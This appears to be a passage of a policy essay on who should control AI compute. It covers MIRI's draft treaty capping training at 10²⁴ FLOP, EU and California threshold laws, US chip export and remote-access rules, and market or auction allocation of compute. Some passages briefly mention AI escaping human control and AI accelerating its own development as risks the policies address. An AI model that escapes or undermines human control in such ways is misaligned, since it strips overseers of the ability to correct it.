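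The ban on heavy post-training would affect people who are nowhere near building the most powerful AI. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project to adapt existing models for "sovereign AI", which a country or organisation controls itself. Its two main models took about 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, both over MIRI's limit for post-training. A small country that wanted a model fluent in its own language and law could easily exceed the limit too.

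The ban could also affect scientific models. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). That is right at the ban's threshold, so a slightly larger successor would need an exception. The draft also counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so a weather service would have to register its machine even if it never trained a language model.

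Frontier developers would bear the heaviest burden. They could sell access to their existing models but could not train successors at anything close to the present scale. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the compute the draft would allow.

### Laws that attach duties to a threshold

Current laws use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to cap compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Sixteen H100 GPUs would need about 40 years to do that much computation. The developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains, but may still train and sell the model.

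California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, according to a reader's reply to MIRI's explanation of its own thresholds. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run. A US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. That order is no longer in force, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

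These laws use the threshold as a filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, then deciding what to do based on that scrutiny. The filter need not be exact, because the European Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* proposes this classification for ESM3.

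If lawmakers set a reporting threshold too low, a harmless developer has to write some unnecessary reports, whereas if they set a compute cap too low, nobody gets the model that developer would have built. However, a developer could comply with every reporting duty and still build something that kills people.

The thresholds also tend to move in opposite directions. A filter meant for the few most advanced models has to rise as those models use more compute, while a cap meant to prevent a dangerous ability has to fall if that ability takes less compute to reach. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising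 the threshold. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Objections to the thresholds

The most common complaint about MIRI's cap is that it is far too low. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute that triggers extra duties in Europe. Other proposed treaties would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded MIRI's threshold, and MIRI itself doesn't think they were dangerous in the relevant sense.

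MIRI answers that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard. It also expects any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it did in 2025. The gap between the ban's threshold and the compute used to train the largest existing models is meant to allow for that improvement.

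This is a good reason for a margin of safety, but it doesn't justify any particular number. It would support 10²³ or 10²¹ just as well as 10²⁴. The driver in the fog loses only a few minutes by stopping, while a halt that lasted decades could lead to deaths if better AI would have led to better medicine. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that is safe, and it accepts that too low a threshold would waste a great deal of value. But it has no way to calculate the right threshold, and it admits that 10²⁴ is a gamble.

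The thresholds may also be too high, or miss some of the compute that improves models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, once accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute and was a fair guide to ability. Much of the improvement in models now comes from other methods. MIRI's draft counts some of these, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, and *Beyond Training* suggests that this could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶.

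The draft leaves inference mostly unrestricted because, in August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could advance AI research much on their own. MIRI accepted that governments would have to control inference as well once models could do this. That point is closer now, since in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say how much. Governments that signed an agreement today might have to monitor how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

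### Two governments deciding for everyone

The draft gives two governments control over a technology that everyone uses. MIRI defends this as reflecting where power already lies. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so both countries have to take part. A small council can also act quickly and could admit more members later.

That answer is practical, but Häggström's objection was about legitimacy, because developers had not asked the people they put at risk. A farmer in Kenya has no more say over the Executive Council than over OpenAI. China does not hold competitive national elections, so half of the council would lack the democratic consent that Häggström wants.

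Supporters of a cap could reply that stopping a risk does not need the same consent as imposing one. A passenger can refuse to let a taxi jump the bridge without asking the other passengers to vote. Similarly, the two governments would be refusing the risk on everyone's behalf, and people could still choose to take it later. This argument is persuasive for the ban on training, at least if the halt is temporary.

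It is much less persuasive for enforcement. States outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips from its members. If one of these states tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. Such strikes would endanger people who never agreed to the treaty. The draft requires them to be necessary and proportionate and has the council review each one. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

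### Inspection and privacy

Inspectors could examine the data for any monitored run, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Governments could also interview AI researchers and track where they work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

The draft includes some protections. Inspectors could not remove data from a training site, and the operators would log the inspectors' access. MIRI also rejects monitoring home computers as morally undesirable, and gives this as one reason to restrict research, since better algorithms might eventually make home computers dangerous. The proposal would therefore protect the privacy of ordinary computer owners by restricting the freedom of a few thousand specialists.

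MIRI's draft responds to the charge that these measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse. A company that built a superintelligence it could control might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and lawmakers could keep the new powers narrow. People who expect superintelligence soon may accept the inspections as the lesser danger, but anyone who doubts that it is coming would see them as a needless loss of privacy.

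The research ban is the hardest part to defend on grounds of liberty. It would stop people from publishing ideas, so an American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to it. MIRI's main precedent is the American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The government tried to enforce that law against a magazine in 1979 and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the law is constitutional.

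### Ending the cap

The agreement would have no end date. In the commentary, MIRI suggests conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions: a field of safety research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. But the articles of the treaty leave the decision to the council.

A state could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other members could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

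Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how eight earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, handled this problem. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its work. Most have provisions for members that want to leave early, and those exits have sometimes gone badly. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

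Finke judges possible conditions mainly by whether they reflect the real danger, but also by whether states can verify them, whether they leave states enough independence and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but only weakly related to safety, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing for a race. Progress in safety research reflects the danger much better, but governments would argue about how much progress was enough and might distrust a panel of experts appointed to decide.

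Under Finke's plan, the cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. That would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

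MIRI's case for an open-ended halt is that five years might not be enough, and that leaders can always shorten a long pause if the problem turns out to be easy. But both members of the council would have to agree to shorten it, and one of them might be benefiting from the pause. Finke's version has the opposite weakness, because a government impatient to resume training could refuse every proposed condition and extension until the five years ran out.

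## The view that states may withhold compute from rivals

MIRI wants its cap to bind every country, including the two that would run it. Defenders of export controls, by contrast, want their own country to keep building powerful AI while its rivals go without the chips. The United States has applied this policy to China since October 2022 through rules issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. These rules also affect many countries that are not U.S. rivals.

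### The case for export controls

Supporters of this view argue that advanced chips have military uses, that a government should protect its own citizens first, and that refusing to sell is milder than using force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supports the first claim by citing an American intelligence assessment that AI could improve military systems, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The same chip can train a customer-service chatbot or a system that picks targets, and a seller can't supply it for the first purpose only. But the bureau also expects AI to improve access to health care, education and food, so a country that goes without chips loses these benefits as well as weapons.

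The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a version of the second claim in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He argued that everyone has a duty to protect other people, but that people are better protected if each state takes responsibility for a particular population. Similarly, a beach is safer with an appointed lifeguard than with a hundred well-meaning swimmers.

Goodin also pointed out that states may do things to their own citizens, such as tax and conscript them, that they may not do to foreigners. Partiality therefore lets a government help its own citizens first, but does not obviously let it harm anyone else.

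Export controls can harm foreigners or merely withhold help from them, depending on who would have made the sale. An American company that keeps its own chips is declining to help. But American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and they can stop a Malaysian company from renting out chips it already owns. Preventing other people from trading with each other is closer to harm and needs a stronger justification.

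The third claim is true, since withholding chips kills nobody. But the comparison with force matters only if force is a real alternative. In most years the alternatives are to sell with conditions, inspect the buyers or spend more on defence, and export controls may be harsher than any of these.

### A world quota for chips

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an unusually explicit scheme for dividing compute among countries. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), compared it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War.

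The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) put countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips more or less freely for use in those countries. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in the middle tier, and each had a quota. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described this tier as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia".

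The bureau set the quotas in units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, it takes the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes makes speeds at different levels of precision comparable. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same for both.

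| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Quota for each middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

Small orders did not count against a country's quota, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. A government could also double its quota by giving Washington security assurances.

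Only trusted operators could have run the largest data centres. A company from the United States or a partner country could have obtained one approval covering most of the world. It would then have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the first tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle tier could have applied for approval in one country at a time if it met strict security standards and had no ties to the armed forces of embargoed countries. Its limit in each country would eventually have been more than six times the quota for the country as a whole.

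The quota was a crude way to share chips. India and Switzerland had the same quota, which came to one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 180 in Switzerland. The rule also gave no method for dividing a country's quota among the companies there. CSIS, a Washington research institute, expected businesses to apply before they had firm orders, to reserve a place.

Equal quotas make more sense if the aim was to prevent any middle-tier country from becoming a major centre for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the rule was intended to keep the world's most critical data centres largely in the United States and its closest partners. Rhodium Group inferred that it was also meant to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. If that is right, the duty to protect citizens justifies only part of the rule. A government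 may promote its own companies, but that is a poor reason to cap Poland's computing power.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Selling to China with conditions

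In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China. It had previously reviewed license applications under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant could show a special reason. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies.

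The seller must certify that exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that such customers need. Its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

These conditions suggest that the bureau wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and that it doesn't regard an H200 in China as an intolerable danger in itself. That could be a security aim, since military strength is relative, but it is much broader than keeping chips out of weapons programmes, because almost any improvement in a rival's economy would count against that aim.

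### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. Congressman Michael Lawler called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to stop these rentals, effective three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

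Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the figure at about 750 H100s. At the speed Sastry and colleagues assumed, that many would need almost three years to train GPT-4. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several sites, because the bureau counts linked data centres together.

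A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, among them China, Russia and Iran but also Haiti and Lebanon. The rule also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them. If a data centre won't tell an exporter enough about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

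Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle what happens to an operator that applies for a licence but has not received one by then.

The rule exempts computing that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but the exporter has to report the arrangement. Katten warns that another passage of the rule seems to require a licence for these systems too after the 90 days.

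The bureau now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. In reviewing applications, the bureau considers American security, how well the country enforces export controls and how far it cooperates, according to National Law Review (2026).

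The bureau may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which the House of Representatives has passed but which is not law. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Bank Mellat won its case partly because the British Treasury had not let it reply beforehand. A Malaysian data centre could make a similar complaint, although the 90 days give it some time to adjust.

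### Judging a company by its parent

The headquarters test restricts a company because of what its parent's government might make it do, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Defenders can point out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so the good intentions of a subsidiary's managers may offer little protection. An exporter can also find out where a parent is based far more easily than what a customer intends. And if the test ignored parents, a Chinese company could avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore.

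This reasoning resembles the case for quarantine, which restricts people for the risk they pose and not for anything they have done. A quarantine is fair only if people who turn out to be healthy can leave. The remote-access rule offers companies a similar way out, because the bureau will consider each licence application on its merits. But Legal 500 notes that the bureau has not explained which factors it will weigh, so an innocent company doesn't know what it has to prove.

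A company in Shanghai can apply to buy H200 chips and have its application reviewed case by case, whereas its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. Fear of Chinese military use can hardly explain the stricter rule for the subsidiary, since the army could get chips more easily in Shanghai.

The exemption for recommender systems shows that the bureau is sometimes willing to judge compute by its use. A Chinese-owned company that analyses medical scans might reasonably ask for the same treatment. Both this company and an online shop that runs a recommender system could switch their chips to military work overnight without anyone outside noticing, so that risk is not a reason to treat them differently.

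The list of countries is also too broad for its purpose. The worry that a powerful state with advanced AI could make use of its companies applies to China but not to Haiti. The headquarters test groups very different countries together, which is the opposite of the Treasury's mistake in the Bank Mellat case, where it singled out one bank from others like it. The practical effect is small, because few Haitian companies want to rent 750 H100s. A parent company's location is a reasonable first filter for large orders, but it should not settle the matter unless the company has a fair chance to rebut it.

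### What the United States owes to third countries

Malaysia and Brazil are under no arms embargo, but they are on the new list because the bureau thinks others may divert chips through them. Matthias Hendrichs, a consultant quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. That supports listing the four Asian countries but doesn't explain why Brazil is listed.

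Hendrichs expected months-long delays to new projects by companies with Chinese links. He said the rule would also affect anyone in the region who wants to own chips, including research institutes and governments building their own AI systems. These buyers pose no threat to the United States, so it owes them at least a reason, a way to qualify for supply and a burden no heavier than its security requires.

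The exemption for American companies makes the last of these duties hard to meet. Amazon can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one and wait. The difference has a security reason, because American authorities can punish an American parent company more easily. But the United States already uses a milder measure in the United Arab Emirates, where recipients it has approved in advance need no licence. It could approve trustworthy Malaysian and Brazilian operators in the same way. Unless the bureau can explain why that would not work, the five-country rule fails the third question of the proportionality test.

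Inspections might be another alternative to licences. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. But American authorities still suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diverting chips to China, even after an on-site check in June 2025. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. Inspections may therefore need to be more frequent or more thorough to replace licences.

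The rule also exposes companies in these countries to retaliation from China. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, write that China warned in May 2025 that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be violating Chinese law. If China responded to the new rule in the same way, a Singaporean company could have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The United States can foresee such a response and take it into account, even though it does not control what China does.

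Defenders reply that nobody has a right to American technology, and that a seller may attach conditions to a sale. This is a good answer to a company placing a new order, but a weaker one to an operator that bought its chips when the bureau was advising that it could rent them to anyone, and that now needs permission to keep its customers.

### Bystanders and economic sanctions

Philosophers have discussed similar harms in work on economic sanctions. Joy Gordon argued in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), written while the United Nations had Iraq under severe sanctions, that sanctions resemble a siege, with the poor and the sick suffering first and the leaders last, if at all. Just war theory forbids armies to target civilians, although it sometimes permits harming them as a side effect of attacking a military target. Gordon objects that sanctions often rely on civilian suffering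 as a means of putting pressure on a government.

Chip controls mostly escape this objection because they work by denying access. They would succeed completely if they kept the Chinese army from getting better AI and nobody else in China noticed any difference. The Malaysian operator's losses likewise do nothing to protect the United States. Losing access to chips is also much less serious than losing food or medicine. The objection would still apply to some extent if Rhodium Group is right that the Diffusion Rule aims to make other countries dependent, since such a policy uses those countries as a means.

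Side effects still have to be proportionate. In *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015), James Pattison argued that critics like Gordon overstate their objections and underestimate the case for sanctions. If some harm to innocent people can be acceptable, defenders of chip controls can accept that some people in Malaysia will lose, as long as they show that the security benefit is large enough, which depends on whether the controls work.

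Someone who is justified in harming another person can still owe them something for it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but should still pay for the furniture. If the United States has to disrupt Malaysian businesses to protect itself, it might similarly owe them quick decisions on licences, help with the cost of compliance or compensation, and the 90-day period falls far short of that.

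John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says the new US rule on AI chip exports closes "dangerous export control loopholes", according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*. The Commerce Department says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. China's foreign ministry has called the rule economic coercion, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*, though China itself banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

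If every state may withhold goods with military uses from its rivals, China's gallium ban was as legitimate as the American chip controls. Some defenders may accept that. Others will argue that it matters what the rival would do with the goods, and that China would use AI for mass surveillance or to threaten its neighbours. This is a better reason to refuse chips to the Chinese state, but it requires evidence about particular users beyond the fact that they are in China.

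## The view that owners and prices should decide who gets compute

Export controls stop a willing seller from supplying a willing buyer. People who favour markets would normally let the two of them decide whether to trade. They argue that whoever paid for the machines may set the terms for using them, that prices direct scarce compute to the people who value it most, and that high prices bring new supply. The ownership argument is about rights, so it could hold even if markets worked badly, while the arguments about prices depend on how compute markets behave in practice.

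### The owner's claim

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended private ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from someone who was entitled to it and freely gave or sold it. On this view, if a company bought its chips honestly, other people have no claim to them, however much good they could do with them. Likewise, the MIT hackers' enthusiasm for the TX-0 gave them no right to use it.

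Owners also bear the losses when they misjudge demand. AI companies often have to buy compute before they know how much their customers will want, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Someone who takes that risk has a fair claim to the profit if the guess turns out well. But this supports charging a high price more than turning away a customer who would pay it.

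Even Nozick thought there was a limit to an owner's right to set prices. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. A chip designer that depends on TSMC is closer to the position of someone who needs that water than most users of AI are, since they can choose among several sellers.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has tried to reconcile owners' rights with fair access in its code of ethics. ACM (1992) told its members to get approval before using anyone else's system, including its computer time. Owners could restrict access as long as they did not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. ACM added that in a fair society everyone would have an equal opportunity to use computers or benefit from them, but that this ideal did not justify unauthorised use.

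ACM (2018) gave owners somewhat less freedom. Under the revised code, owners' restrictions must be consistent with its other principles, including giving priority to the needs of less advantaged people when interests conflict. Members may also use a system without authorisation if they have a "compelling belief" that this serves the public good. ACM's example is a security team that attacks a web host serving criminals, so the exception probably would not cover a student who uses a cluster overnight without permission.

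Under the 2018 code, people who run systems that have become part of society's infrastructure also have a duty to set policies for fair access, "including for those who may have been excluded". An owner's duties therefore grow as more people come to depend on the system. A start-up with eight chips to rent would be largely free to choose its customers, but a cloud company that runs hospitals' records would not. ACM can discipline members who break the code, but it has no power over companies. The code also does not explain how to divide compute when there is too little for everyone.

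### What a price does

Asking users how much compute they need is a poor way for an owner to allocate it, as Sharpe (1969) explained in *The Economics of Computers*. Researchers "require" an almost unlimited amount of computer time at the highest priority, and one user can get more only if another gets less. When compute is free, users lose nothing by exaggerating their needs. If they have to pay for it, they have a reason to ask only for what is worth the price.

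Lai, in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a server. Under a common rule, the administrator gives each user a weight, wᵢ, and the user's share of the server is:

share = wᵢ / Σw

If Alice has a scheduling weight of 2 and Bob has a weight of 1, Alice gets two-thirds of the server whenever both are using it. That is wasteful when her program is only cleaning up memory and Bob has a customer waiting. Bob could ask her to give way, but she gains nothing by agreeing.

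Lai would instead give Alice and Bob a regular income of credits, with Alice getting twice as much as Bob, and let them bid for the server. Each user's share of the server is their bid divided by the sum of all bids. Alice has a reason to save her credits for urgent work, so Bob can get most of the server when he needs it. Over a long period, she can still do twice as much work as he does.

Lai tested the idea by simulating ten users whose tasks had different values and deadlines. When selfish users could set their own weights, they all chose the maximum. Under heavy load, the server spent its time on tasks that missed their deadlines, and the users got no benefit. With credits, selfish users did about as well as users who honestly reported what each task was worth.

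This is good evidence that prices can discourage exaggeration. But Lai programmed the bidders to budget sensibly and gave them all the same income, so the simulation is a poor guide to a market in which some bidders are a thousand times richer than others.

### The Harvard auction

Harvard University had already auctioned time on its PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at a time, in the 1960s. People bid for blocks of time, as the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described in 1968. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) call this a manual futures market, because people ran it by hand and bought the time in advance.

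The price of an hour of computing time rose and fell with demand, which gave users a reason to work at unpopular times if they could. Users paid in an artificial currency, and the university could give more of it to projects it considered more important. Users needed time to learn how to bid well, according to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011).

Sutherland's auction also avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly budgets. If everyone gets an allowance on the first of the month, some people run out early and others rush at the end to spend what they have left. An auction can prevent this by returning the currency to users once the hours they booked have passed.

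Someone at Harvard still had to judge whose work mattered most in order to decide how much currency each project got. Bidding only determined who got which hours. In a market that uses real money, no one makes that judgement, and how much users can bid depends on their wealth instead.

Later designers made bidding simpler. Waldspurger and colleagues built Spawn, a system that sold idle time on networked computers through sealed bids. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Suppose a slice of time is worth 10 credits to Ann, and her best rival bids 7. Ann pays 7 whether she bids 8, 10 or 50. Her best bid is 10, the slice's value to her, because a lower bid could lose her the slice without reducing her price, and a higher one could make her pay more than the slice is worth.

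*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an auction for teams that share clusters around the world. The operator sets a starting price for each pool of machines based on how busy it is, then raises prices until demand no longer exceeds supply. If one resource is much cheaper than another, teams can redesign their programs to use it, which they would have no reason to do under a queue.

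Auctions are not widely used for sharing computers. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues explain in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that users find it hard to predict how much compute they will need or to put a value on it. Artificial currencies also cause problems, because heavy users run out of credits, other users hoard them, and the credits given to newcomers cause inflation.

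Shneidman and colleagues suggest trying real money as a way to allocate machines, but they admit that researchers dislike losing a machine to colleagues who can pay more. They point out that research grants already have this effect, but a researcher usually wins a grant by persuading a panel that the work is worth funding, which is a better reason for priority than wealth alone.

They also note that a community using a market has to decide what it wants. Some communities would rather favour small experiments or under-represented groups than give compute to whoever values it most. Lai replies that the designer of a market can pursue some of these aims, for example by moving credits from rich users to poor ones, though users then have less reason to spend carefully.

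### Heavy users and light users

Suppose a provider has 120 units of compute a day. Ninety light users want 1 unit each and ten heavy users want 10 each, so together they want 190. If the provider sets a cap of 3 units per user, it can serve every light user in full and give each heavy user 30 per cent of what they want:

(90 × 1) + (10 × 3) = 120

If the provider sells to the highest bidders instead, and the heavy users outbid the rest, only 20 light users get anything:

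(10 × 10) + (20 × 1) = 120

Suppose a unit is worth $5 to a heavy user and $2 to a light user. The compute is then worth $330 to the people who get it under the cap and $540 under the auction. The $210 difference arises because the auction moves 70 units from light users, who lose $140 of value, to heavy users, who gain $350. Economists would call the auction more efficient, because the heavy users could compensate the light users and still come out ahead. But in an ordinary auction the heavy users pay the seller, and the 70 light users who miss out receive no compensation.

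The dollar values also depend on how much money people have. A student who can offer only $2 might need her unit more than an advertising agency that offers $5. A high bid is good evidence of a strong need only when the bidders have similar means.

The result changes if the provider has users bid with equal credits instead of dollars. Suppose each of the 100 users gets 1.2 credits a day, and unspent credits expire. At a price of 0.4 credits per unit, every light user can buy the 1 unit they want and every heavy user can buy 3, which is what they got under the cap. The light users lost out in the dollar auction because others could outspend them, so an auction in which everyone has the same budget need not shut them out.

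| Rule | Light users served | Units for each heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3 units | 90 of 90 | 3 |
| Auction won by heavy users | 20 of 90 | 10 |
| Auction with equal credits | 90 of 90 | 3 |

Equal credits also have a disadvantage, because a heavy user whose work is more valuable cannot outbid the others unless the provider lets users save credits for important days, as Lai would. A heavy user might also be a company that uses its 10 units to answer questions from a thousand patients, and capping it at 3 units could deprive more people than the auction would.

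### The shortage of 2026

When demand exceeded their supply of chips in the spring of 2026, AI developers could have let prices determine who got compute, but they mostly limited use instead. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster during peak hours (8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays). Those hours covered most of the working afternoon in London but fell at night in Tokyo.

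OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute. At the time, four million developers a week were using Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI also set daily limits for customers on its Plus plan and introduced a $100-a-month plan. Google had already limited free access to its Gemini 3 model after a surge in demand the previous November.

Lennart Heim told Scientific American that a customer on a flat-rate plan of $20 a month often uses more compute than $20 can buy. Customers who pay by the token pay for what they use, so providers mostly put rate limits on subscriptions. Heim expected companies to raise prices eventually, but said that for now they preferred limits, so that everybody could still use the product.

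These limits protected light users much as the cap of 3 did, but probably for commercial reasons. The companies were competing for customers. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own, according to Axios. A company that keeps light users to win market share might care less about them once it has won. By November 2026, subscription allowances had already fallen to a fifth of their peak, according to Sheetal Lalwani of the Indian payments company Juspay, quoted in Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026).

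Prices played a larger part in the market for renting chips. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents rose by 20 to 70 per cent in a year. But Rediff found that even Indian companies with funds to spend were waiting three or four months for chips, and Juspay's suppliers had told it to expect three to six months.

In a textbook market, the price would rise until the queue disappeared. Instead, according to Rediff, buyers tried to secure capacity with three-year commitments like the ones CoreWeave asked for, which put start-ups at a disadvantage. Some companies therefore got chips because their businesses were more predictable, not because they valued the chips most.

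### Whether high prices bring more supply

One argument is that high prices bring new supply. If renting out a processor earns much more than it costs to add one, owners can profit by adding more, as *Incentive Engineering* explains. Over time, the extra processors should bring the price back towards the cost of supplying them.

Companies have responded to the demand for AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year. Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal and grew at those rates, supply would cover 30 to 40 per cent of demand after one year.

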